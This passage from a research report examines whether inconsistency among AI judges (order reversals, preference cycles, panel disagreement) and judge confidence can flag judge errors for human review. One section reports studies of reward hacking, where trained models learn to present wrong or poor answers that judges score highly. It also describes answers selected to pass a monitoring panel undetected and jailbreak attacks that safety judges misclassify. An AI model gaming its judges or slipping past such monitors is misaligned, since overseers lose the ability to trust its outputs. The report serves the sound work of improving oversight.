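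A panel can also disagree when every member is wrong. On 22 of those 51 items, the judges split between two incorrect labels, so a disagreement flag would have caught them. On the other 29, all nine gave the same wrong label. No rule based on the panel's votes could have separated those 29 from the 290 unanimous verdicts that were right.

Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest error correlation, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.16. An operator who wants judges with different weaknesses has to measure how their errors correlate on labelled items.

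### Choosing a second judge

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found somewhat more independence among weaker judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges counted as about 3.5 independent votes.

Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91–93% of the pairs from RewardBench 2. Their average error correlation was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Adjusting for how difficult each pair was for the small models barely changed this correlation. The cause is unknown. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models on preference data with reinforcement learning, their error correlation fell slightly, but the training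 was brief.

The errors of leading and small models had little in common, with an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the panel from 1.88 effective votes to 3.83. This does not necessarily mean that an operator should pair a strong judge with a weak one.

For escalation, this would usually be a bad choice, because a weak judge disagrees mainly when it is wrong itself. If two judges each have error rate $e$ and their errors have correlation $r$, the second is also wrong on a share of the first one's errors equal to

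$$e + r(1-e)$$

If two judges each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second judge is also wrong on about 60% of the first judge's errors. In a choice between two answers, two judges that are both wrong give the same verdict, so their verdicts would differ only on the other 40%. A similar calculation applies when the error rates differ. The table uses the average accuracies that Hossain and colleagues report, 92% for the three leading judges and 66% for the small ones, and assumes that the first judge has made 800 errors on 10,000 pairs.

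| Second judge | Pairs on which the two disagree | First judge's errors among them | Share of its errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | about 650 | about 320 | 40% |
| A small open model | about 3,480 | about 440 | 55% |

The small model exposes more errors in total, but reviewers would have to read more than five times as many pairs. If they could review only 500 disagreements, they would find about 250 errors with the leading model as the second judge and about 60 with the small one. So an operator with a limited team should look for a second judge that is accurate as well as different. The number of effective votes measures only the difference. These estimates come from 400 pairs. Across the 95% interval for the correlation, a second leading model would expose between 29% and 53% of the first one's errors.

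Other evidence also suggests that a second model can catch errors that reruns miss, though the benefit varies widely. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. Zhang and colleagues found far more overlap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the finance questions. They counted 282 items out of 4,264 that both models got wrong, compared with about 45 expected if the errors were independent. That baseline implies that each model erred on roughly 10% of items, so about two-thirds of each model's errors were shared. The two studies count overlap differently, since Tan and colleagues required the second model to repeat the same wrong answer consistently. Still, a second judge may catch much less when the models are stronger and the questions are harder.

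A panel's error may also come from a group of judges that share a weakness. Hossain and colleagues looked at 319 RewardBench 2 pairs that the majority of their ten small judges got wrong. Removing one group of judges with correlated errors gave the right majority on 104 of them. That count leaves out any correct majorities that the removal would have overturned, so it doesn't show that the smaller panel was better. But it suggests recording which judges dissented as well as how many, because two dissenting votes from outside such a group may be a stronger warning than two from inside it.

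A second model can help without giving a verdict. Tan and colleagues ran the first model's answer through a second model and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activations. They combined its score with that of a similar classifier trained on the first model's activations. On self-consistent errors, the first model's classifier alone had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86, and adding the second raised the range to between 0.81 and 0.93. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped. The method takes one pass through the second model for each answer, but it needs labelled examples and access to both models' internals.

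### Training judges to be consistent

Developers often treat contradictions as a defect and try to remove them, but this can leave the errors in place and make them harder to find. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, reviewers found about 250 errors by checking 500 pairs on which the judge reversed its answer. Suppose a developer trains the judge to give the same answer each time it sees a pair, without making it more accurate. The reversals disappear, but all 2,000 errors remain. Reviewers would then have to choose pairs at random, and checking 500 would find only about 100 errors.

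Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest real test, in *ELSPR*. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare answers from 14 language models, and looked for groups of answers among which its preferences were circular. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and threw out the verdicts that didn't fit the ranking. About 80% of the verdicts remained. They then trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on all the verdicts and another on the cleaned set.

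The judge trained on cleaned verdicts was more consistent, with the share of answers caught in circular preferences falling from 64.3% to 50.5%. These rates are much higher than the cycle rates reported earlier because they count answers rather than triples, and because a verdict that reverses after a swap counts as a tie and can complete a circle. Removing a random 20% of the verdicts had no such effect, so the gain came from which verdicts Yu and colleagues removed. Agreement with human preferences barely changed, rising from 66.5% to 67.1%.

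On these numbers, about a fifth of the inconsistency disappeared, while disagreements with people fell by only about 2%. This looks like the case of fewer warnings and almost as many errors. But the human labels may be too noisy to show an improvement. Yu and colleagues cite 65.7% agreement among human annotators on this kind of task, so a judge at 66.5% had little room to improve. The averages also don't show whether the remaining contradictions became a better or worse guide to the judge's errors. Finding out would require comparing error rates on consistent and inconsistent items before and after the training, using questions with known answers.

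Removing contradictions can also improve accuracy, as it did in *TrustJudge*, where Wang and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities across both orders. This method doesn't change the judge itself, so an operator can save the verdict from each order before averaging the probabilities, then use the averaged verdict and keep any reversal as a warning.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning before a verdict also tends to make judges more consistent, and here the evidence that accuracy improves is stronger. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that reasoned first were more accurate and kept the same verdict about 91% of the time in tests of bias, compared with 85% for judges that didn't reason first. The effect on consistency depends on the model. When Feng and colleagues told judges to skip the explanation, weaker ones became much less consistent on hard pairs, while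 a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, were as consistent as before or slightly more so.

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in many ways, so it is hard to tell from most comparisons between them how reasoning affects the errors that remain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by testing two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Each model answered each question eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off, on five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

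Two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on than with it off in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% on one set of mathematics problems and from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond. The chance also rose in all nine comparisons limited to questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode, so the increase didn't come only from reasoning solving the easier questions.

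This made self-agreement a slightly weaker warning of errors. On the mathematics set, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the smaller model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the larger one. On the other four sets combined, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one. But there were also far fewer errors to catch, as the share of questions that the models got wrong at least five times out of eight fell from 37% to 14% on average.

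Turning reasoning on reduces errors by more than enough to make up for the weaker signal from self-agreement. Suppose that, with reasoning off, a flag catches 80% of the questions that a model mostly gets wrong. In a set of 1,000 questions, that leaves about 74 of them undetected. With reasoning on, the flag would have to catch only 46% to leave the same number. An operator should therefore choose the mode that makes fewer errors, even if self-agreement is less useful for detecting the errors that remain.

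Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always reduce errors, however. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason before labelling the sentence pairs, the accuracy of the majority verdict fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. The judges' average error correlation also rose from 0.391 to 0.456, which reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.94 and left the operator with less independent evidence for finding errors.

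An operator who changes the judge's model, prompt or training should measure its error rate again on labelled items, including those on which its verdicts are fully consistent. Fewer flags could mean that the judge has improved or that its mistakes have become consistent, and people can tell which only by checking a random sample of the unflagged verdicts.

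## Can inconsistency expose answers made to fool the judge?

The judge's errors discussed so far arose without anyone trying to cause them. Whether inconsistency exposes an adversarial item depends largely on which judges it was made or selected to fool.

Disagreement between judges may catch inputs that mislead judges only because they are unusual, as well as answers made to fool one particular judge. It tends to fail when answers were selected because they scored well with the whole panel that later checks them, as can happen when a developer uses the same panel to train a model and to monitor it.

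### Unusual inputs and answers aimed at one judge

Much of the evidence concerns reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers and often act as judges during training. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five base models that differed only in their random seed. The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores diverged on less familiar answers. When scoring the same 16 answers, two reward models with different base models gave their top score to different answers more than half the time. Disagreement can therefore flag an unfamiliar input even when all the judges did equally well in testing.

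This may not work for the strangest inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a group of models shows its uncertainty well on borderline cases but understates it far from the training data, where all the models may make the same wrong guess.

Disagreement between judges also grows when a developer trains a model to score well with one of them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini rewarded a small model for meeting rubric criteria on medical and science questions. Three stronger judges from different companies graded the same answers but played no part in the training. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria that GPT-4o mini had newly credited. The share that all three outside judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger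 training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. Comparing GPT-4o mini with the outside judges would have revealed a growing problem.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested deliberate attacks by training a model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. The reward models' disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on the attacks. This is strong evidence that disagreement can expose an attack on one judge. However, the training rewarded disagreement, so it produced the kind of attack that disagreement can reveal. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would look for answers that both judges scored highly.

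Attacks designed for one judge can also fool others. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks carried over between open judge models 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, so a second judge would often have been fooled too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to get high ratings from a small judge, and its answers also fooled two larger judges. GPT-OSS-120B had supplied the small judge's training labels, so it is unsurprising that they shared a weakness. GPT-4.1 had not supplied any labels, yet it preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

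### When the panel picks the answer

A small model shows why selection by the whole panel is harder to detect. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the score that judge $j$ gives an answer into three parts:

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

Here $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges share, and $u_j$ is judge $j$'s own error. Suppose there are two judges, and $q$, $c$ and each $u_j$ are independent and normally distributed across answers, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judges' errors then have a correlation of 0.5, close to the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models.

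A developer draws 100 candidate answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. The table gives averages over many questions. The flag in the last row marks answers whose two scores are unusually far apart. The cut-off is set so that 5% of ordinary answers are flagged.

| | Random answer | Best of 100 by judge 1 alone | Best of 100 by both judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
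| Shared error | 0 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| Judge 1's own error | 0 | 1.45 | 0.79 |
| Judge 2's own error | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Judge 1's score | 0 | 4.34 | 3.97 |
| Judge 2's score | 0 | 2.90 | 3.97 |
| Typical gap between scores | 1.13 | 1.63 | 1.13 |
| Share that the flag catches | 5% | 16% | 5% |

When judge 1 picks alone, it tends to pick an answer that it overrates. Judge 2 doesn't share that error, so its score is 1.45 points lower on average, and the flag catches three times as many answers as usual, though still only about one in six.

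When the answer with the highest average score from both judges wins, 2.38 of its 3.97 points are error, but the gap between its two scores is no wider than for a random answer. The average depends on the shared error and the sum of the two private errors, while the gap depends on the difference between the private errors, which in this model is unrelated to their sum. Selecting for a high average therefore inflates the score without widening the gap that is supposed to warn of error.

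Searching 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises the overrating from 2.38 points to 3.65, while the gap stays the same. Adding judges helps only with the private errors. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same shared error would overrate the best of 100 answers by 1.77 points.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal the shared error. If an answer's true quality were one point lower and the shared error one point higher, each judge's score would stay the same. No calculation on those scores can distinguish the two cases, so the operator needs outside information, such as a human label or a known correct answer.

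Averaging several judges is still worthwhile. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging all five models' scores selected a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about three percentage points more than using a single reward model. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the panel usually missed a correct answer when there was one. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly selected better answers than a plain average.

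### Training against several judges

Training a model on judges' scores is a more powerful kind of selection, because the model learns from each round which answers the judges score highly. A rise in scores without a matching rise in quality is usually called reward hacking.

In 2023 experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues found that a group of reward models is harder to fool than a single one, but can still be fooled. When reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat the original model's summary 90% of the time with a varied group of five and 85.3% of the time with a single reward model. In training, however, every model in a group could give high scores to the same bad habit. About 8% of the preferred answers in one dataset contained lists, but after training against the group, roughly half of the model's answers did.

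More recently, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found the same limit in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a small model on school mathematics, rewarding it when evaluator models judged its answer correct. With one evaluator, accuracy first rose above 90%, but in longer training it collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had learned to present wrong solutions in ways that most of the evaluators accepted.

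Outside information worked better than extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts gave a single evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the training questions, the collapse largely disappeared.

Judges can also share an error because they share instructions. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, rubric-based judges preferred its answers to the original model's, while judges without the rubric preferred the original's. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated grading, reports that the judges without the rubric preferred the original's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate and less concise. Judges that work from the same rubric will all miss what it omits, however different the models are. Asking one judge for an overall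 comparison without the rubric could reveal such a problem.

### Judges under adversarial conditions

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the largest set of human labels on this question. The researchers tried several attack methods to get four open models to comply with 100 harmful requests. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers on a five-point scale from harmless to harmful, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four specialised safety judges.

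The judges did little better than chance. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, three of the four were right between 51% and 59% of the time. Changing the cut-off didn't help much. For one judge, the AUROC for separating harmful answers from harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on the same model.

These figures don't cover the full range of answers a safety judge has to classify, because a fifth judge had already marked every labelled answer as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals that the other four judges would have classified easily. Those four were also small, specialised models, so leading general-purpose models might do better.

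The researchers also tested whether agreement between the judges meant that they were right. If a share $p$ of the judges call an answer harmful, their agreement score is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A unanimous verdict scores 1 and an even split scores 0. With four judges, a 3–1 split scores 0.19. The researchers averaged this score over the answers to each request and found no reliable link between the average and accuracy. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

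Those averages can't show whether disagreement picks out the wrong verdicts within a request. A separate test partly answers this by measuring how often one judge was right about an answer when the other three were all wrong. For the three judges whose overall accuracy appears above, the rate was only 17% to 30%. In the remaining 70% to 83% of these cases, all four were wrong, so a disagreement flag would have missed the error.

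Selecting among many answers made the false alarms worse. One attack method draws up to 10,000 answers and succeeds if the judge marks any of them as harmful, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested more capable judges on a much smaller scale. An attacking model spent up to ten rounds trying to get Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2 to comply with one of five harmful requests. The same three models judged each reply on a scale from 1 (firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The attack succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations, and each time all three judges gave the reply a 4 or 5. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was firm or soft.

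In *ADVERSA*, a rule that escalated any difference in scores would have sent human reviewers mainly refusals and only one of the four successful attacks, the one the judges scored 4, 5 and 4. That would be fine if the unanimous verdicts were right, but Owiredu-Ashley reports no human labels to check them against. The attacker also targeted the models that answered, not the judges, and never saw the judges' scores. The paper therefore shows where judges disagree during an attack on another model, but it doesn't test whether disagreement reveals a judge that has been fooled.

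### Why ordinary thresholds fail on adversarial items

An operator would normally use labelled ordinary items to set a limit on how far apart the judges' scores can be, then accept new verdicts within that limit. This works if the new items resemble the labelled ones, an assumption called exchangeability in conformal methods, but selecting answers for high scores breaks that assumption. In the two-judge example, ordinary answers that pass the 5% flag aren't overrated on average, while answers that both judges selected pass just as often and are overrated by 2.38 points.

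Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement was nearly useless on ordinary answers but informative on their attacks. An operator who tested disagreement only on ordinary answers might have discarded a signal that would have caught some of those attacks.

Setting a safe limit specifically for selected answers takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate an upper bound on how badly their reward models overrated such answers. With 80 labelled pairs of answers, their bound was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs. When the search also learns from earlier scores, the bound holds only if the judges' errors stay within the assumed limits at every step.

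### Reversals, cycles and the missing test

None of these studies measured reversals or cycles on answers made to fool a judge. The Bradley-Terry model suggests that if an attack makes a bad answer look much stronger than its rivals, the judge will rarely reverse its verdict. An answer that beats all its rivals also can't be part of a cycle. If an attack only just tips the verdict, the answers would be nearly tied, so reversals would be common. Rerunning the judge may therefore catch weak attacks but miss strong ones.

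A direct test would need human labels on two sets of answers, one ordinary and one selected because the panel scored them highly. Researchers could then use each signal to choose answers for review, with the same review budget for each, and count the errors found in each set. Existing studies come close, but they measure agreement for each request, test attacks designed to split the judges, or track accuracy without reporting disagreement on individual answers.

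An operator can keep one judge out of training and selection to use as a check. In the two-judge example, a third judge with the same shared error would score the winner 0.79 points lower than the other two did, revealing only a third of the overrating. A held-out judge can also be wrong. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models that they had held back for checking, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended questions. People therefore still need to check some of the answers that every judge liked.

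## Is inconsistency a better warning than the judge's own confidence?

Measuring reversals, cycles or panel disagreement requires extra calls to a model. An operator can get a judge's confidence along with its verdict for almost no extra computation, so they need a reason to make those calls. The two kinds of signal overlap, and several of the best scores combine them.

### Three ways to get a confidence score

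A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). When a judge is about to write "A" or "B", the predictive probability is the one it gives to the verdict it chooses. The model also puts some probability on tokens that aren't verdicts, so Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide by the total for the valid labels:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{chosen label})}{\sum_{\text{valid labels}} P(\text{label})}$$

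If the model gives 60% to A, 20% to B and 20% to everything else, its confidence in A is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

To get a stated confidence, the operator asks the judge for a number. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, asked for a score from 0 (a total guess) to 1 (absolute certainty). This works with any model, including those whose probabilities the operator can't see.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, proposed a third score, which they call simulated annotators. People usually trust a human label more when several annotators agree on it, and the method imitates this with one model. The operator collects a few past preferences from each of several people, then prompts the judge once per person, with that person's choices as examples. With $N$ people, the confidence is

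$$c = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(y)$$

where $p_j(y)$ is the probability of verdict $y$ when the prompt contains person $j$'s examples. If five prompts give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the confidence in A is 0.70. This score falls when the judge is unsure on each prompt and also when the prompts lead to different verdicts, so it is partly a measure of inconsistency.

### Calibration error and the order of the queue

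Studies of confidence usually report the expected calibration error, which measures how far confidence is from actual accuracy. The evaluator sorts $n$ verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten of them. In each bin $B_m$, the evaluator finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that are right, then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

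Suppose the judge in the 10,000-answer example reports 95% confidence on 6,000 answers and is right on 88% of them. On the other 4,000, it reports 75% confidence and is right on 68%. Its overall accuracy is still 80%. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.07 in both groups, so the expected calibration error is 0.07.

An operator with labelled examples can correct this by replacing 95% with 88% and 75% with 68%. The calibration error falls to zero, but the second group is still the more suspect one, and reviewers with 500 slots would still draw on it. The same is true of any recalibration that applies a strictly increasing function $g$, because

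$$c_i < c_j \quad\text{exactly when}\quad g(c_i) < g(c_j)$$

Recalibrating a judge's confidence doesn't change the 500 least confident items, the AUROC or the risk-coverage curve if the items stay in the same order of confidence. Temperature scaling, a common method, preserves this order on two-way choices. It divides the log-odds of the verdict by a constant. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a confidence of 0.75 becomes 0.63.

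Recalibration does matter for a rule with a fixed cut-off. In the example, a rule that accepts anything above 90% would accept 6,000 answers before the correction and none after. Recalibration can also change the order of the verdicts if the operator fits a separate function for each kind of task. If the judge is badly overconfident on logic puzzles but not on chat, a puzzle verdict at 90% may end up ranked below a chat verdict at 80%.

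In practice, one score can also be better calibrated than another but worse at ranking cases. When Badshah and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B to judge pairs from MT-Bench, the model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.114, lower than the 0.174 of the score they proposed. But the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.450, slightly worse than chance, while their score reached 0.777.

### Simulated annotators and GPT-4-turbo

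Jung and colleagues compared the three scores on AlpacaEval, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the AUROC was 0.550 for stated confidence, 0.642 for predictive probability and 0.723 for simulated annotators. The calibration error was about 0.22 for the first two and 0.095 for simulated annotators.

We can estimate how many errors a review team would find at each of these AUROCs by assuming that the scores of right and wrong verdicts follow two bell curves of equal width. With 2,000 errors among 10,000 items, the 500 most suspect items would contain about 130 errors at an AUROC of 0.550, 200 at 0.642 and 280 at 0.723, compared with 100 in a random 500. In the earlier example, 500 pairs on which the judge reversed its verdict contained about 250 errors, and a confidence score would need an AUROC of about 0.69 to match that. Real scores rarely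 follow such curves closely, so these estimates are only a guide.

Much of the gain on AlpacaEval did not depend on imitating people. Jung and colleagues repeated the test with random labels on the example pairs, so that the examples contained no information about anyone's preferences. The AUROC was still 0.705, which preserved more than three-quarters of the improvement over predictive probability. Varying the prompt was apparently enough to reveal most of the judge's uncertainty, as it was with the reworded codebooks in political science. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts, the gain was much smaller and most of it came from real annotators' labels. Predictive probability scored 0.731, random labels 0.734 and real labels 0.755.

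Simulated annotators also helped weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, Mistral 7B's predictive probability scored 0.457, worse than chance, while simulated annotators scored 0.632. Jung and colleagues also measured semantic entropy across 20 explanations that Mistral wrote for each pair. It scored only 0.572 on AlpacaEval but nearly matched simulated annotators on TL;DR (0.650 against 0.654). Simulated annotators, which used five varied prompts, therefore did at least as well as 20 reruns of the same prompt.

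The pairs that this method picks out are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair in a sample from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. An average of 90.2% of people sided with the majority on pairs that the AI judges were confident enough to decide, compared with 81.5% on the escalated pairs. A single reviewer would usually give the majority's answer on an escalated pair, but less reliably than on the others.

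### Averaging the probabilities from both orders

Bidirectional preference entropy, the score that Badshah and colleagues propose, adds an order swap to predictive probability. Call the two answers X and Y.

1. Show the judge X first and Y second, and record the probability $p_1$ that it prefers X.
2. Swap the answers and record the probability $p_2$ that it prefers X, which now has the other label.
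3. Average the two: $\bar p = (p_1+p_2)/2$. The verdict is X if $\bar p$ is above 0.5 and Y if it is below.
4. Convert the average into an uncertainty score: $s = -[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)]$.

The score is highest, at 0.69, when $\bar p$ is 0.5, and falls towards zero as $\bar p$ approaches 0 or 1. Entropy always falls as $\bar p$ moves away from 0.5, so skipping the last step and ranking cases by how close the average $\bar p$ is to 0.5 would give the same queue.

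| Probability of preferring X, original order | After the swap | Average | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

In the third row, the judge favors neither answer in either order, while in the fourth it gives 95% probability to whichever answer comes first. Both rows score as equally doubtful, which is reasonable for deciding which verdicts to distrust, since neither judge has given useful evidence about which answer is better. But the remedies differ. A judge with less position bias may easily settle the fourth pair, while the third may be a real near-tie. The gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$ distinguishes the two cases, and an operator who has already run both calls can record it at no extra cost.

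The score also reflects reversals. If the verdict changes after a swap, one probability is above 0.5 and the other below it, so their average must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Every reversed pair therefore has a confidence below 75%, and any verdict with a confidence of 75% or more must have survived the swap. Unlike a plain reversal flag, the score also ranks reversed pairs against each other and places hesitant but consistent verdicts alongside them.

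Badshah and colleagues tested four open judges on samples of 2,000 pairs from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. They ran simulated annotators only on the two smaller judges because of the cost. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Simulated annotators | Predictive probability | Bidirectional preference entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
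| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.47 | – | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | – | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The new score beat predictive probability in all twelve combinations of judge and dataset, but only Qwen2.5 14B gained much. For Llama, the improvement was at most 0.009. On this evidence, a single probability provides most of the ranking quality achieved with a second call.

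The stronger argument for the second call is that it improves the verdicts, as averaging across orders did in *TrustJudge*. Averaging raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on RewardBench from 75.7% to 80.7%, which removes about a fifth of its errors before any human review. The gains elsewhere were smaller, from 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points. Because averaging changed the accuracy, the AUROCs in the last two columns refer to slightly different sets of errors.

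### Why did simulated annotators do worse?

Simulated annotators beat predictive probability in the first study and lost to it in the second. One reason may be that Jung and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the five prompts, while Badshah and colleagues counted votes. Five votes on a two-way choice can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the score has three possible values and can't distinguish five low-confidence verdicts that agree from five high-confidence ones. The second study also drew each prompt's examples at random from a pool of 50, while the first gave each prompt one real person's choices.

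The choice of judges probably matters as well. The second study used simulated annotators only with Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and the method scored between 0.59 and 0.69. That is close to its 0.63 to 0.70 in the first study with the weaker judges, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. Predictive probability changed more, scoring 0.46 to 0.65 with those two older judges but 0.66 to 0.74 with the small Qwen models. Nobody has run both versions of the method on the same judge and pairs, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

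Stated confidence was nearly useless in both studies. This may be because it varies too little to rank cases, at least in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state almost the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

### Repeated grades on student work

Many judges give a score instead of choosing between two answers. Rerunning these judges can be more informative because their results can differ in more ways. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models grade student answers to 14 questions, on subjects from chemistry to essay writing. Each model graded every answer five times, and the researchers compared 14 ways of turning the repeated grades into a warning score.

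The entropy of the grades, $-\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$, was the best measure on average. Here $p_g$ is the share of the five runs that gave grade $g$. Grades of 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 have an entropy of 0.67, and grades of 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 have 0.95. A score based only on the size of the majority would be the same for both answers, since three runs gave a 3 each time. But entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the grades are. Grades of 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 also have an entropy of 0.67, although a reviewer would probably want to see that answer before the one graded 3, 3, 3, 2, 2.

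Other scores compared the judges' written explanations instead of the grades, for example by counting shared words. These scores usually did worse, but not with every model. In case studies on two public datasets, comparing grades worked better for Stable LM 2 1.6B, the weakest grader, while comparing explanations worked better for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest. Li, Yang and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's more coherent explanations. Explanations can also differ when all five grades are the same, which may help.

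Entropy's lead was modest. Its average rank on AUROC was 4.7 out of 14, and the best-performing score varied most from question to question. The study provides little evidence on whether reruns are a better warning than the judge's confidence, because it tested neither stated confidence nor token probabilities, and average ranks don't show how well any score found errors.

### Stated confidence in reasoning models

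The results are different for reasoning models. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on exam questions in 17 subjects. The table shows the AUROCs for stated confidence (averaged over the runs that gave the majority answer), self-consistency (the same measure as Ding's self-agreement), and a plain average of the two.

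| Subjects | Stated confidence, 1 run | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Self-consistency, 2 runs | Self-consistency, 8 runs | Both, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Asking the model once for a confidence figure did better than running it twice and checking whether the answers matched (self-consistency). Self-consistency improved with more runs but, on average, remained worse. The clearest exceptions were law and the AIME mathematics competition, where self-consistency did better with both two runs and eight, though the AIME result is based on only 60 questions.

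In 14 of the 17 subjects, combining both signals over two runs gave a higher AUROC than using either one alone over eight. Del and colleagues found that the two signals rank questions rather differently when there are few runs, especially in mathematics, so each adds information that the other lacks.

Part of this gain probably comes from using stated confidence to break ties in self-consistency. With two runs, self-consistency can only be 1 or 0.5, so it divides the questions into two large groups but can't rank the questions within each group. The difference between 1 and 0.5 changes the plain average by 0.25. If stated confidence lies between 0.7 and 1 on most questions, it can shift the average by at most 0.15. The combined score then puts every disagreement ahead of every agreement in the review queue and uses stated confidence to order the questions within each group. This would also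 explain why the exact weights hardly mattered in the experiment.

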